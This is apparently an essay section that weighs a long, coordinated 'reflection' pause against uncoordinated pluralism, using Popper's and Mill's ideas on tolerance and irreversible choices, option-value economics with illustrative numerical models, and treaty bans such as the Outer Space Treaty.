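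Plato's ideal state, as Popper reads it, comes even closer to Hanson's static world. *The Open Society*, a UCL chapter, explains that Plato wanted philosophers to rule because only they could see the true form of the good. Their main task was to stop all social change, with the help of a class of soldiers or police, and so keep society as close as possible to the ideal. Ord, by contrast, would delay a few changes because nobody yet knows what the good is. But both plans would need police, and Popper objected to giving anyone that much power, however wise they were.

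Two later writers have used Popper against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They were attacking a working paper in which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argued that people evaluating actions can often ignore all the effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. Vaden Masrani, in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, quotes Popper's rule that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". Popper thought people agree more readily about present evils than about an ideal, because those who suffer from the evils can describe them.

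Ben Chugg argued in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* that ignoring near-term effects removes the feedback people need to correct their moral views. He pointed out that past ideologies had excused horrors by appealing to a glorious future, and quoted Mao on the brightness of communism. But he called the parallel between longtermism and authoritarianism weak, if only because nobody had yet put longtermism into practice.

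Both essays are stronger objections to the draft they criticise than to the long reflection. Ord wants ordinary life and most progress to continue while people reflect, so he doesn't need anyone to ignore the next thousand years. Chugg concluded that the best anyone can do for the future is to protect the ability to make progress and correct mistakes, which is nearly what Ord and MacAskill say the long reflection is for. Popper's rule about sacrifice is harder for them to satisfy, because a delay harms people who would have benefited from the forbidden technology, and if it lasts for centuries, many of them will die without getting anything in return.

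### Schliesser on authority that nobody granted

Schliesser makes his main complaint in a 2022 post, where he asks what gives MacAskill and his colleagues the authority to act as "the philosophical legislators of much of the future". In the next post of the series, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lasting lock-in resulted from conquest, so he thinks anyone who wants values to remain open to change should study the institutions that prevent empires. MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed in ancient China. Schliesser adds that historians also call this the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helped keep values diverse. He does not think diversity requires permanent war, but he finds MacAskill strangely uninterested in what else might sustain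 it.

The same post quotes a premise from a paper that MacAskill cites on how advanced AI could cause lock-in. According to the paper, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, the institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. Schliesser thought it utopian to expect the great powers to agree on such an institution. But an authority that enforced the long reflection would need much the same agreement and the same power to defend itself. If the premise is correct, the proposed safeguard could be an effective means of lock-in.

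MacAskill had written that "we" should push for open-minded values if lock-in is coming anyway, and that it would be better still to remove the risk of lock-in altogether and assure everyone that it had been ruled out. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) granted that this was well meant and that MacAskill was proposing nothing illegal, but objected that MacAskill, or the movement he was shaping, was presuming to act as humanity's partial legislator without the consent of the living, let alone of future people.

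This complaint seems unfair to someone who only argues for a pause in a book, since anyone who proposes a policy is addressing people who have not yet agreed to it and can say no. Future people cannot consent to a delay, but they cannot consent to the alternative either, in which the first group to settle the galaxy would also be legislating for everyone who came after. The complaint has more force against an authority that enforces the pause, because it would have to restrain people who had considered the proposal and rejected it.

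Schliesser borrows from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas the idea that people have a basic interest in not being forced to serve ends they find repugnant. MacAskill wants a plurality of values, but he also wants people to be open-minded and willing to explore moral ideas. Schliesser replies that real pluralism means tolerating people who are neither. He expects those who feel overruled or ignored to become indignant and resist. Over several centuries, an authority coordinating the pause would probably meet a lot of resistance, and it would then have to give up or become stronger.

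This is a bigger problem for MacAskill than for Ord. A community that believes God has already told it how to live has no reason to spend centuries looking for the answer. MacAskill's list for viatopia includes people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values, so somebody would have to persuade this community to start. Ord's bans would not affect it unless it tried to build a superintelligence or send ships to another galaxy.

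## What Popper's paradoxes of freedom and tolerance permit

Popper objected to rule by a few, but he also thought that members of an open society may use force against people trying to destroy it. A defender of the long reflection can ask whether that permission extends to people who would lock in the future for everyone else. Popper's best-known remarks on the subject are in note 4 to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. According to Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, he barely returned to the paradox of tolerance for the rest of his life, so an argument based on his view has to rely heavily on a few paragraphs.

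### Three paradoxes in one note

Popper (1945) describes the paradox of freedom in *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*, an extract from his book's notes. He argues that freedom from any restraining control must lead to very great restraint, because it "makes the bully free to enslave the meek". He finds a version of the idea in Plato, who used it for a very different purpose.

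The paradox of tolerance is that "unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance". If tolerant people refuse to defend their society against the intolerant, the intolerant will destroy them, and tolerance with them.

The paradox of democracy is that a majority may decide "that a tyrant should rule". Popper credits the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with first suggesting that majority rule could contradict itself. Popper adds that similar arguments apply to every theory of sovereignty, meaning any theory that gives a person or group the final say. A wise king, for instance, might decide that a fool should succeed him.

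*Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012) calls this the least known of the three paradoxes, though Popper had a recent example of it. James Kierstead and Michael Johnston, quoted in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025), point out that Popper had lived through the Reichstag's vote to hand power to Hitler's cabinet. The example is imperfect because the Nazis had already arrested or driven away many of the deputies who would have voted no.

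Popper thought people could easily avoid all three paradoxes by not asking for unlimited freedom, unlimited tolerance or unlimited majority rule. He wanted them to ask instead for a government that treats citizens as equals, protects them from one another, tolerates everyone who is prepared to reciprocate, and answers to the public. He recommended controlling that government through majority votes and institutions that keep the public well informed, but added that "no infallible means exist".

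### When Popper would suppress a movement

Popper thought that suppressing an intolerant philosophy "would certainly be most unwise" as long as people can answer it with argument and public opinion keeps it in check. But he wanted the tolerant to claim the right to suppress it, by force if necessary, and to use that right when argument and public opinion stop working. He thought they needed this right because the philosophy's followers may refuse to argue. Their leaders may tell them that argument is deceptive, forbid them to listen to it, and teach them to reply with "their fists or pistols".

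The passage ends more harshly, with Popper writing that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, like incitement to murder or to a revival of the slave trade. Taken alone, this would let a government prosecute a preacher nobody listens to. It fits better with his preference for argument if he meant people who urge others to persecute someone, and not everyone with a bigoted opinion, but he does not make that distinction.

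In a later chapter, quoted in *Does Popper's Paradox of Tolerance defend free speech or censorship?*, Popper connects rationalism with the other person's "right to be heard". He adds that people have a duty to answer those their actions affect. An authority that stopped people from settling another galaxy would therefore owe them a hearing and a reply.

These conditions are a problem for the long reflection, because the people most likely to do something irreversible may be willing to argue. A company could publish its reasons for building superintelligence, debate its critics in public, and then build it. Space settlers could be model democrats. Popper's test identifies people who reject argument, but someone who welcomes argument can still end it by mistake. Defenders of the long reflection need a more general principle than Popper's to justify restraining that person.

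### No choice may abolish the means of revising choices

In all three paradoxes, an unlimited liberty permits its own destruction, so Popper would limit it enough to preserve it. Defenders can generalise this remedy to say that people may make any choice that doesn't abolish the means by which they or others revise their choices. Those means include elections, courts, a free press and, most basically, living people to use them.

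Popper never states this principle, and the paradoxes do not strictly entail it. The harm to the meek is already a sufficient reason to stop a bully from enslaving them. The paradox of democracy comes closer, because a majority that elects a tyrant gives up its own power to change its mind as well as everyone else's. But the minority and all later voters are still victims. The principle would be more secure if it also held for someone who gave up only his own freedom.

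John Stuart Mill discusses such a person in *On Liberty* (1859). He notes that a contract selling oneself into slavery is void in most civilised countries. This looks like an exception to his rule that adults may do as they like in matters that concern only themselves. Mill explains that we respect a person's voluntary choice partly because it is evidence that he finds the result desirable, or at least endurable. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. His remaining a slave is no evidence that he wants to be one, because he cannot leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that anyone be "free not to be free".

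This is close to an argument from error correction. A servant who stays for twenty years gives us evidence about the job because he could have resigned, whereas a slave who stays that long gives us none, even if he once agreed to be a slave.

Mill thought the reasons applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any contract, except those about money or things worth money, should leave people with no freedom to withdraw. He reported the Prussian philosopher and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that promises of personal service should bind only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage. Mill broadly accepted this as law, but added that people acquire moral obligations when they lead others to rely on them or have children. He also conceded that ordinary life continually requires people to accept some limits on their freedom.

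Mill's precedent supports the principle better than it supports the means of enforcing it. A slavery contract depends on courts and police to enforce it, so a state can defeat the contract by refusing to help. The state doesn't have to monitor or restrain the man, who can keep working for his master as long as he wants. But a fleet on its way to another galaxy doesn't need a court's help to keep going. Somebody would have to stop it before it left, which would require powers that Mill's judges never needed.

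The principle also permits some irreversible acts. If a town floods a valley to make a reservoir, the valley may be gone for good, but the residents can still vote out the council and refuse to flood another valley. Similarly, a value can last a very long time without anyone abolishing the means of changing it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson takes MacAskill to mean by lock-in a point in time when the values that control actions stop changing. That could happen because dissenters are in prison, which the principle condemns, or because each generation hears the alternatives and keeps what it has, which the principle permits.

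### MacAskill's lock-in paradox

A society that adopted this principle permanently would have locked something in. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. A Happier World, which made a video series based on *What We Owe the Future*, concludes that keeping values from being locked in means locking in values such as reason, reflection and empathy. It calls this "a paradox we're happy to live with". It does not mention Popper, but his paradox of tolerance has the same form, since a tolerant society must also make an exception to its own principle and refuse to tolerate one thing.

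Popper's tolerant government requires less of people than the long reflection does. They need only tolerate others in return, so it can include the closed-minded people whom Schliesser thought MacAskill had neglected.

MacAskill himself gives a reason to keep the list short. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He concluded that we should not lock in the Western values we happen to have. That conclusion could apply just as easily to empathy, at least if locking in empathy means fixing one culture's idea of it. It is harder to apply to the means of revision, because people need those means to find out whether any of their other values are mistaken.

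But even the short list undermines the natural reply to Stein's warning that future generations might regret openness. The reply was that they could always end it later, but the principle forbids that. If an ordinary majority can repeal the principle, the paradox of democracy returns, and if nobody can, as with the unamendable clauses in some constitutions, the principle is itself an example of lock-in.

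Ord suggested making such commitments very difficult, but not impossible, to overturn. This leaves some risk that people will abolish the means of revision, and some risk that they will be unable to drop a bad rule. Popper denied that any means of control was infallible, so he could probably have accepted such a compromise. Defenders of the long reflection will find it harder to accept, because they want protection against mistakes that people can make only once.

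### A coup, a star system and an act that might be irreversible

A coup that ends elections is the clearest violation. It does not matter whether the plotters mean well or a majority supports them, since neither they nor their supporters will be able to reverse the decision peacefully afterwards. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, argues that the loss would be greater in the future than it is now. People will face a wider range of possible policies and know less about which are good, and a longer-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for much longer.

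Settling another star system is different. If a thousand people flew to a nearby star and set up a democracy there, both they and the people they left behind could revise their own arrangements. Neither group could easily correct the other, because a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years. But Popper's open society gives its members power over their own rulers, and it is not obvious that they also need power over people who have left.

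Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* explains MacAskill's fear that the first space settlers' norms, laws and distribution of power could decide who may use other worlds, and so carry present inequalities far into the future. Goldstein and Salib answer that the first owners of a resource rarely determine who ends up with it. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes, and democracies can break up firms that grow too powerful. Goldstein and Salib therefore favor dividing space into clearly defined, medium-sized pieces of property, even if they go to whoever gets there first.

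The comparison with Standard Oil is weaker than it seems. The American government could break up the company because both were in the same country, but a government on Earth could not enforce a judgment against settlers dozens of light years away without something like an invasion. Competition might still wear down the settlers' advantage, but only if others could reach the same resources, and MacAskill worries that they could not.

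The principle would therefore forbid sending a fleet of machines to claim star after star under instructions that nobody, including the senders' descendants, could alter. But it gives no reason to stop a single settlement in one star system, because that would leave the rest of the galaxy open. Many defenders of the long reflection want a broader restriction. MacAskill, for example, would have humanity put off spreading across the stars at all.

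The settlers' children make the case for restraint a little stronger, because they would be born in a place they did not choose and might have no practical way to leave. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that liberals' reasons for valuing freedom are also reasons to care about the freedom of people who do not exist yet. On that view, the settlers should at least leave their children a government they can change. This does not show that the settlers should stay at home, since every parent decides where a child is born.

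The hardest case is an act that might abolish the means of revision but probably won't. Mill distinguishes a known danger from a possible one. An official who sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and has no time to warn him, may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide.

Critics of the long reflection cannot simply apply this rule, because the man on the bridge risks only himself. Mill allows that even a probability of damage to others can justify interference, though he does not think it always does. Warnings alone might not be enough. Suppose that over several centuries people propose three hundred ambitious projects, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of permanently ending everyone's ability to change course. If the authorities only issue warnings and all the projects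 go ahead, the chance that at least one ends that ability is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. If the authorities forbid all three hundred, they will stop about 297 that would have done no such harm.

The numbers are invented, and real risks would vary widely, but both policies look bad unless somebody can tell the dangerous projects from the harmless ones. Mill was pessimistic about giving officials that job. He thought governments abuse the power to prevent crimes far more easily than the power to punish them, because they can describe almost any legitimate action as making some crime easier. It would be at least as easy to describe an action as contributing to lock-in, and nobody could disprove the charge for centuries.

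His discussion of poisons suggests a middle course. People want poisons for useful purposes as well as for murder, so he would not ban them or demand a doctor's certificate in every case. He would have sellers label the bottle, record the buyer's name and the quantity, ask what the poison was for, and sometimes require a witness. Public registration could similarly reveal a risky project while people could still argue about it. But registers worked for poisons partly because the police could catch a murderer afterwards, so they would be a poor safeguard against an act that left no police to respond.

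### Why critics can claim the same principle

The principle also applies to the enforcing authority. Suppose every government signed a treaty that created a body to prevent lock-in and gave it enough weapons that nobody could ever disband it. The governments would have freely chosen to abolish their means of revising that choice. They might have excellent motives, but so might a majority that voted for a tyrant. Popper says his argument applies to every theory of sovereignty, which includes rule by careful guardians as well as rule by the people.

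Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion from the literature on AI. They discuss *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), which MacAskill cites on how AI could cause lock-in. Its argument depends on a "dominant institution" that no one can challenge militarily or economically, and they note that no such institution has ever existed. They point out that regular elections, separated powers and individual rights all work to prevent one, and suggest that these may be the most important protections against lock-in.

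Defenders can reply that even a permanent enforcing authority lets people revise most things if its task is narrow. A permanent body that could only stop nuclear launches would take away a choice that hardly anyone should want, and people could still change their taxes, their religion and their rulers. This reply is good for some tasks but weaker for others. A permanent ban on leaving the solar system would decide a large part of humanity's future, and if people discovered that the ban was a mistake, they could do nothing about it.

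The obvious solution is to make the authority removable, but then people who want to commit a forbidden act can first campaign to abolish the body that forbids it, and they may win. In ordinary politics Popper would accept that risk, because voters who dismiss a good government can usually elect another, but an irreversible lock-in might deny them that chance.

The defenders' fear is therefore reasonable, but it does not justify an authority that nobody can remove. Most of the acts such an authority would guard against only risk ending revision. Someone who thinks that risk serious enough to justify force can hardly accept an authority whose design makes the loss certain, unless its powers are very small.

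A legal right to remove the authority might not be enough either. Mill thought the strongest reason for limiting government was the evil of adding unnecessarily to its power, and he used the Russian bureaucracy as an example. The Czar could send any one official to Siberia, but he could not govern without the officials as a group, and they could block a decree by not carrying it out. Mill thought even a revolution would change little if nobody else could do the officials' jobs. An authority that had spent two centuries inspecting the world's laboratories might be just as hard to replace, even if its founding treaty allowed it.

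## Open options compared with working institutions

A choice can stay open in law while nobody is able to carry it out, as with Mill's Czar. "Preserving error correction" can therefore mean keeping many futures reachable, so that no past act rules out what people later want, or keeping the press, courts, elections, science and dissent through which people notice errors and act on them. MacAskill lists the two separately in Forethought's essay on viatopia, and a society can have either without the other.

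### Options without critics

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper asked how scientific progress could be stopped. His answer, which *Popper’s Institutional Turn* (2017) quotes at length, was to close or control laboratories, journals, conferences and universities, then suppress books, printing, writing and finally speech. As the 2010 post *situational logic in the poverty of historicism* explains, he thought the exercise would show that a psychological urge to improve cannot explain progress by itself.

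People could in principle reverse each of these measures, for example by reopening a laboratory or starting another newspaper. But an authority that took all of them would stop people from finding out which future to choose, even if it started no nuclear war, settled no planet and kept every future within reach.

A society might also freeze itself voluntarily. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that people today are probably doing something terrible without knowing it, and considers whether they should respond by doing only what survival requires and avoiding anything with long-term repercussions. He rejects this because they would neglect their duties to help others and would learn nothing, so that "our children would be as ignorant as we are".

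Like Popper, Williams thinks that correction requires both recognising the wrong and being able to change it. In his example, a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer can design a net that does not harm them. The dolphins keep dying until the three combine what they know and persuade either the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them.

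Popper traced the objectivity of science to public criticism, and thought the impartiality of individual scientists was mostly a result of that criticism. Competing hypotheses need people to argue for them, people to judge them, and even a public. A long reflection could therefore contain ten billion thoughtful people and still fail if they had no good way to challenge one another or to be heard by whoever made the decisions.

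### Critics without options

Suppose the town that flooded its valley for a reservoir also has a free press and honest courts. Ten years later, botanists show from dried specimens that farmers could have bred a much better crop from a wild grass that grew only in that valley. Newspapers report the mistake, courts compensate the farmers, and voters dismiss the council. These institutions have all worked, but they cannot bring back the grass because it is extinct.

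The town has lost only one crop. If the mistake had instead fixed the future of the whole civilization, people could understand exactly what they had done wrong and still be unable to correct it.

A law can have nearly the same effect. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, hoping to stop the southern states from seceding. If enough states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented further amendments on the subject. Abolitionists had already recognized that slavery was wrong and were arguing against it in newspapers and speeches, but the amendment would have taken away their main lawful means of ending it.

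Williams makes a milder complaint about Prohibition. Congress could have given itself the power to ban alcohol by ordinary law, but it put the ban itself in the Constitution. A later majority that had lived with the policy and knew more about its effects could not end it without a supermajority. He would prefer sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people with experience of it choose to renew it.

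### Why an open option can be valuable

Economists have a theory of what people gain by postponing an irreversible choice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

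The OECD textbook chapter *Quasi-option value* shows why keeping options open can be valuable, using the example of a forest that people could clear for farming. If they wait, they will learn how valuable the forest is. If it proves very valuable, keeping it is worth 320 and clearing it 140. If it does not, keeping it is worth only 60 and clearing it is still worth 140. People who wait can therefore keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, but people who clear it today cannot use what they learn later.

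People who promise to keep the forest forever also cannot act on what they later learn about its value, because they would have to keep it even if it turned out to be worth only 60. Option value is therefore a reason against a permanent ban as well as against hasty development. Defenders of the long reflection can use option value to support a pause, but only if people can end the pause when they learn that they should.

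Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let *K* be the uncertain future benefit of keeping the forest and *D* the benefit of developing it. Leaving aside what happens in the first period, the option value is:

E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*])

E is the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The first term is the expected value of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the expected value of choosing without them, based only on averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can ignore them and make the choice they would have made otherwise.

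Fisher adds that postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because the decision-maker can still act on it. A society needs working institutions to learn and open options to use what it learns, so the theory does not support protecting one at the expense of the other.

The theory also does not forbid irreversible acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply it to a wild perennial relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The chance to learn more was worth a further $0.328 billion. Developing the land at once is therefore justified only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

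Studies of actual choices do not show how large option value is in general. According to the OECD, research on Costa Rican forests found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

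*Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) reports that Arrow and Fisher thought the idea might apply to decisions outside environmental economics. The long reflection is a much more ambitious application than preserving a forest, because people would be learning about their own values as well as the facts.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose humanity is considering one irreversible project, such as settling the galaxy according to a single plan. The project is worth +100 if present values are right and −100 if they are wrong, and never doing it is worth 0. If the chance that present values are right is 0.6, acting now is worth:

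0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

Now suppose society waits. Let *c* be the probability that, if its values are wrong, it finds the error and acts on it by dropping the project. If its values are right, it goes ahead and gains 100. If they are wrong, it still goes ahead with probability 1 − *c*, and loses 100. Waiting is therefore worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × (1 − *c*) × 100 = 20 + 40*c*

The option value is 40*c*. If society is certain to correct its error, waiting is worth 60. If *c* is 0, as in the frozen society, waiting is worth 20, the same as acting now, so that society gains nothing by keeping every option open. A lively society that acts now also gets 20, however good its institutions are, because they have no decision left to improve.

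In its earlier calculation, the Global Priorities Institute used even odds and assumed that people would learn the truth and act on it, which makes *c* equal to 1. A lower figure is more realistic, because *c* combines Williams's two steps. With a 0.8 chance that people recognise the error and a 0.5 chance that they then act on that knowledge, *c* is 0.4. Williams doubts that knowledge spreads well enough for the second step. He pointed out in 2015 that many voters and legislators still rejected evolution and human-caused climate change, despite near consensus among experts.

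It is also easy to overestimate *c*, because it covers only cases where society's values are wrong, and some wrong values make people worse at discovering the error. A society that despises a minority, for example, is unlikely to listen to that minority's complaints, so its record of correcting mistakes about bridges or medicines would be a poor guide to *c*.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes Gloor's doubts about option value and similar ones from Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that most expected future harm comes from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents. The post is about whether preventing extinction preserves valuable options, and a commenter objected that its title made the criticism sound too general. The criticism applies less strongly to the long reflection, because the reflection is also supposed to prevent such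 agents from taking control.

### A pause compared with uncoordinated pluralism

Society might also wait without a coordinated pause. Under uncoordinated pluralism, countries and groups would go on arguing, experimenting and competing, and nobody would be responsible for preventing lock-in. The danger is that somebody locks in the future before the others have found their mistakes. Let *r* be the chance of that, and *c′* the chance of correcting an error under pluralism if no such lock-in occurs.

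A pause has a different danger, which is that it hardens into a permanent regime. Let *q* be the chance of that. If both permanent outcomes are worth 0, the two approaches are worth:

- Pause: (1 − *q*)(20 + 40*c*)
- Pluralism: (1 − *r*)(20 + 40*c′*)

With *c′* at 0.8, pluralism is worth 52(1 − *r*). For different values of *c* and *q*, the table gives the value of the pause and the level of *r* above which the pause is better than pluralism.

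| Chance of correction during the pause (*c*) | Chance that the pause hardens (*q*) | Value of the pause | Pause wins if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 46.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 32.4 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 31.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 21.6 | 0.58 |

If a pause leaves the institutions as good as they would have been under pluralism, the comparison depends only on which permanent outcome is more likely. A pause with a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent is then better if the chance of lock-in without it is above 10 per cent. Ord and MacAskill have roughly this situation in mind.

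Hanson and Stocker expect something closer to the bottom row. Halving the chance of correction, with *q* still at 0.1, raises the threshold for *r* from 0.10 to 0.38. Raising only *q*, to 0.4, has about the same effect. Making both changes raises the threshold to 0.58, so a defender of that kind of pause would have to show that lock-in is more likely than not without it.

The two changes would probably happen together, because an authority that silences its critics also silences the people who would tell the public that the pause had gone on too long. A society that kept a free press and real elections during the pause would learn more and find the pause easier to end.

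In the bottom row, the pause is worth only 1.6 more than acting now, even though acting now has a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The pause would be worth less than acting now if *q* were above about 0.44, and so would pluralism if *r* were above about 0.62.

The example assumes that the pause doesn't improve correction. Defenders might call this unfair, because centuries of patient inquiry could make *c* higher than *c′*. If *c* reached 1 and *q* stayed at 0.1, the pause would be worth 54 and would beat pluralism even if there were no chance of anyone locking in first. But *c* would have to exceed about 0.94 for the pause to beat pluralism in that case, and nobody has shown that any institution corrects moral errors that reliably.

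The model does not give values for *r* and *q*. Estimating *r* requires evidence about whether the world without a pause is an open competition or a race, and estimating *q* requires evidence about whether people manage to correct or dismiss powerful authorities.

### What the model leaves out

The model uses a single number for *q*, although *q* depends on how long the pause lasts. If the pause has a 1 per cent chance of hardening into lock-in each century, *q* is about 0.1 after a thousand years, 0.4 after five thousand, and 0.63 after MacAskill's ten thousand. At 0.63, the pause is worth only about 22 even if *c* is 1. The risk of lock-in under pluralism would also build up over time, but these figures suggest that a longer reflection is better only if it improves correction fast enough to make up for the additional risk.

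Delay also has a downside. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) shows that an irreversible investment should go ahead only when deferring it would cost more than waiting is expected to gain. In the worked example, with no risk of hardening, waiting is worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than 40*c*. With the risk included, the limit is 26.8 for the good pause in the top row and only 1.6 for the one in the bottom row.

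The size of the loss from delay depends on whom one counts. If the future lasts a billion years, as MacAskill assumes, and its value is spread evenly, a delay of ten thousand years loses 0.001 percent of that value. People who die during the delay would see the loss differently. Williams cites Nick Bostrom's remark that if a cure for old age took one more year to find, more people would die than live in Canada. Ord would let most medical research continue, which could avoid many of these deaths unless the cure depended on a technology that the pause restricted.

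Waiting can also cause the irreversible harm that people hoped to avoid. In an OECD example, governments avoid spending money they cannot recover by postponing emissions cuts until they know more, but warming continues in the meantime and may be irreversible. The model also assumes that the project will still be possible after the pause.

Even in economic theory, irreversibility does not always favour waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. That exception could matter for a pause in which successive generations give something up.

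The model also leaves out false alarms. A society might wrongly conclude that its values are mistaken and drop a project worth 100. If it does this with probability *f* when its values are right, waiting is worth 20 + 40*c* − 60*f*. If *c* is 0.4, waiting is worse than acting now when *f* exceeds about 0.27. Ord's supermajority rule would make disastrous projects less likely to pass, but it would also block some good ones.

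A more fundamental assumption is that people can learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, contrast this with situations where only development produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. They agree with earlier critics that the case for some development is stronger in such situations. But they think most environmental uncertainty is different, because scientists can study a plant's medicinal properties without destroying the land it grows on.

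A long reflection would face both kinds of question. Scientists can investigate whether dolphins are conscious without doing anything irreversible, but people would probably have to found a society on another planet to learn what kind would develop there. A pause that forbade the first small settlement might therefore reduce *c* while appearing to keep every option open.

Some recent mathematical work supports a compromise. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, study an investor who learns faster about a project the more they have put into it. Under some conditions, the best strategy is to invest gradually. *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (2025) considers a similar case, in which each investment immediately provides new information about the project. Investing gradually is close to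 Popper's advice to proceed in small steps, except that the investor cannot reverse any of them. It works only if the early steps are small enough that people can survive getting one wrong.

More information is not always safer, either. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) describes economic models in which people keep an activity going at the edge of collapse. In these models, more precise information can make a catastrophe more likely, because people react to it more sharply and their reactions cause the collapse. Something like this could happen to Stocker's fragile pause. If inspectors published good evidence that one country was almost ready to launch a settlement fleet, other countries might hurry to launch first. This risk is an argument for secrecy, but secrecy would weaken the public criticism that *c* depends on.

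Finally, the model values both permanent outcomes at 0, but either could be much worse. Keeping the future open also leaves open some futures that nobody should want. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long and happy future also raise the chance of a long and miserable one.

A permanent pause would stop the project, but it could also make existing wrongs permanent. Williams imagines a society that is 95 per cent confident that each of fifteen independent practices is not a moral catastrophe. The chance that none of them is a catastrophe is 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 46 per cent. A regime that froze those practices for good would more likely than not preserve at least one catastrophe.

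The result of the comparison can depend entirely on which permanent outcome is worse. In the bottom row, *c* and *q* are both 0.4. If lock-in by whoever gets there first is worth −100 and a hardened pause is worth 0, the pause wins once *r* exceeds 0.20, down from 0.58. If lock-in is worth 0 and a hardened pause is worth −100, the pause as a whole is worth −18.4 and loses even if lock-in without it is certain. If both are worth −100, the threshold is about 0.46.

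## Bans on named irreversible acts compared with a general pause

The chance that a pause becomes a permanent regime depends largely on how much the enforcing authority has to control. A ban on one named irreversible act leaves people free to do everything else, so the authority has much less to control than under a general pause. If a short list of such bans could prevent lock-in, defenders of the long reflection could get most of what they want with much less risk of a permanent regime. Governments have already banned particular acts in space, in biology and in Antarctica, so there is some evidence on when such bans hold.

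### What makes a narrow ban cheap to enforce

Suppose someone would gain *G* by breaking a ban, and the authority catches violators with probability *d* and imposes a penalty worth *P*. A purely self-interested person obeys if *dP* is greater than *G*. If the gain is worth 10, the penalty has to be worth more than 20 when the authority catches half of all violators, and more than 100 when it catches one in ten.

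A ban is easy to enforce if violators gain little and the act is discrete and visible, so that everyone can tell when somebody has committed it. Enforcement is also easier if few people can commit the act, because the authority then has fewer people to watch.

The ban should also remain useful after someone violates it, as laws against murder do. But if the first violation would be a permanent catastrophe, punishment comes too late, so the authority has to monitor preparations instead, many of which will have legitimate uses. This is awkward for defenders of the long reflection, because they most want to ban acts that would cause permanent harm even if committed only once.

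### Three treaties

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty or by occupying it. More than a hundred states have joined. Each must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, but the treaty created no inspectorate or court, and a member can leave on a year's notice. Even so, no state has claimed land on the Moon. Colombia and several other equatorial countries came closest to a breach in 1976, when they claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. Other states ignored the claims and kept putting satellites there.

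A territorial claim is worthless if it is secret, and other states can defeat a public one by refusing to recognise it. But the ban has not yet been tested in a case where breaking it would be very profitable. Some governments also now read it more narrowly, although its wording has not changed since 1967. A 2015 American law lets companies own the materials they extract from asteroids and the Moon, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. On this reading, a company may own the ice it digs out of a lunar crater but not the crater itself, a distinction that would matter little once it had taken all the ice.

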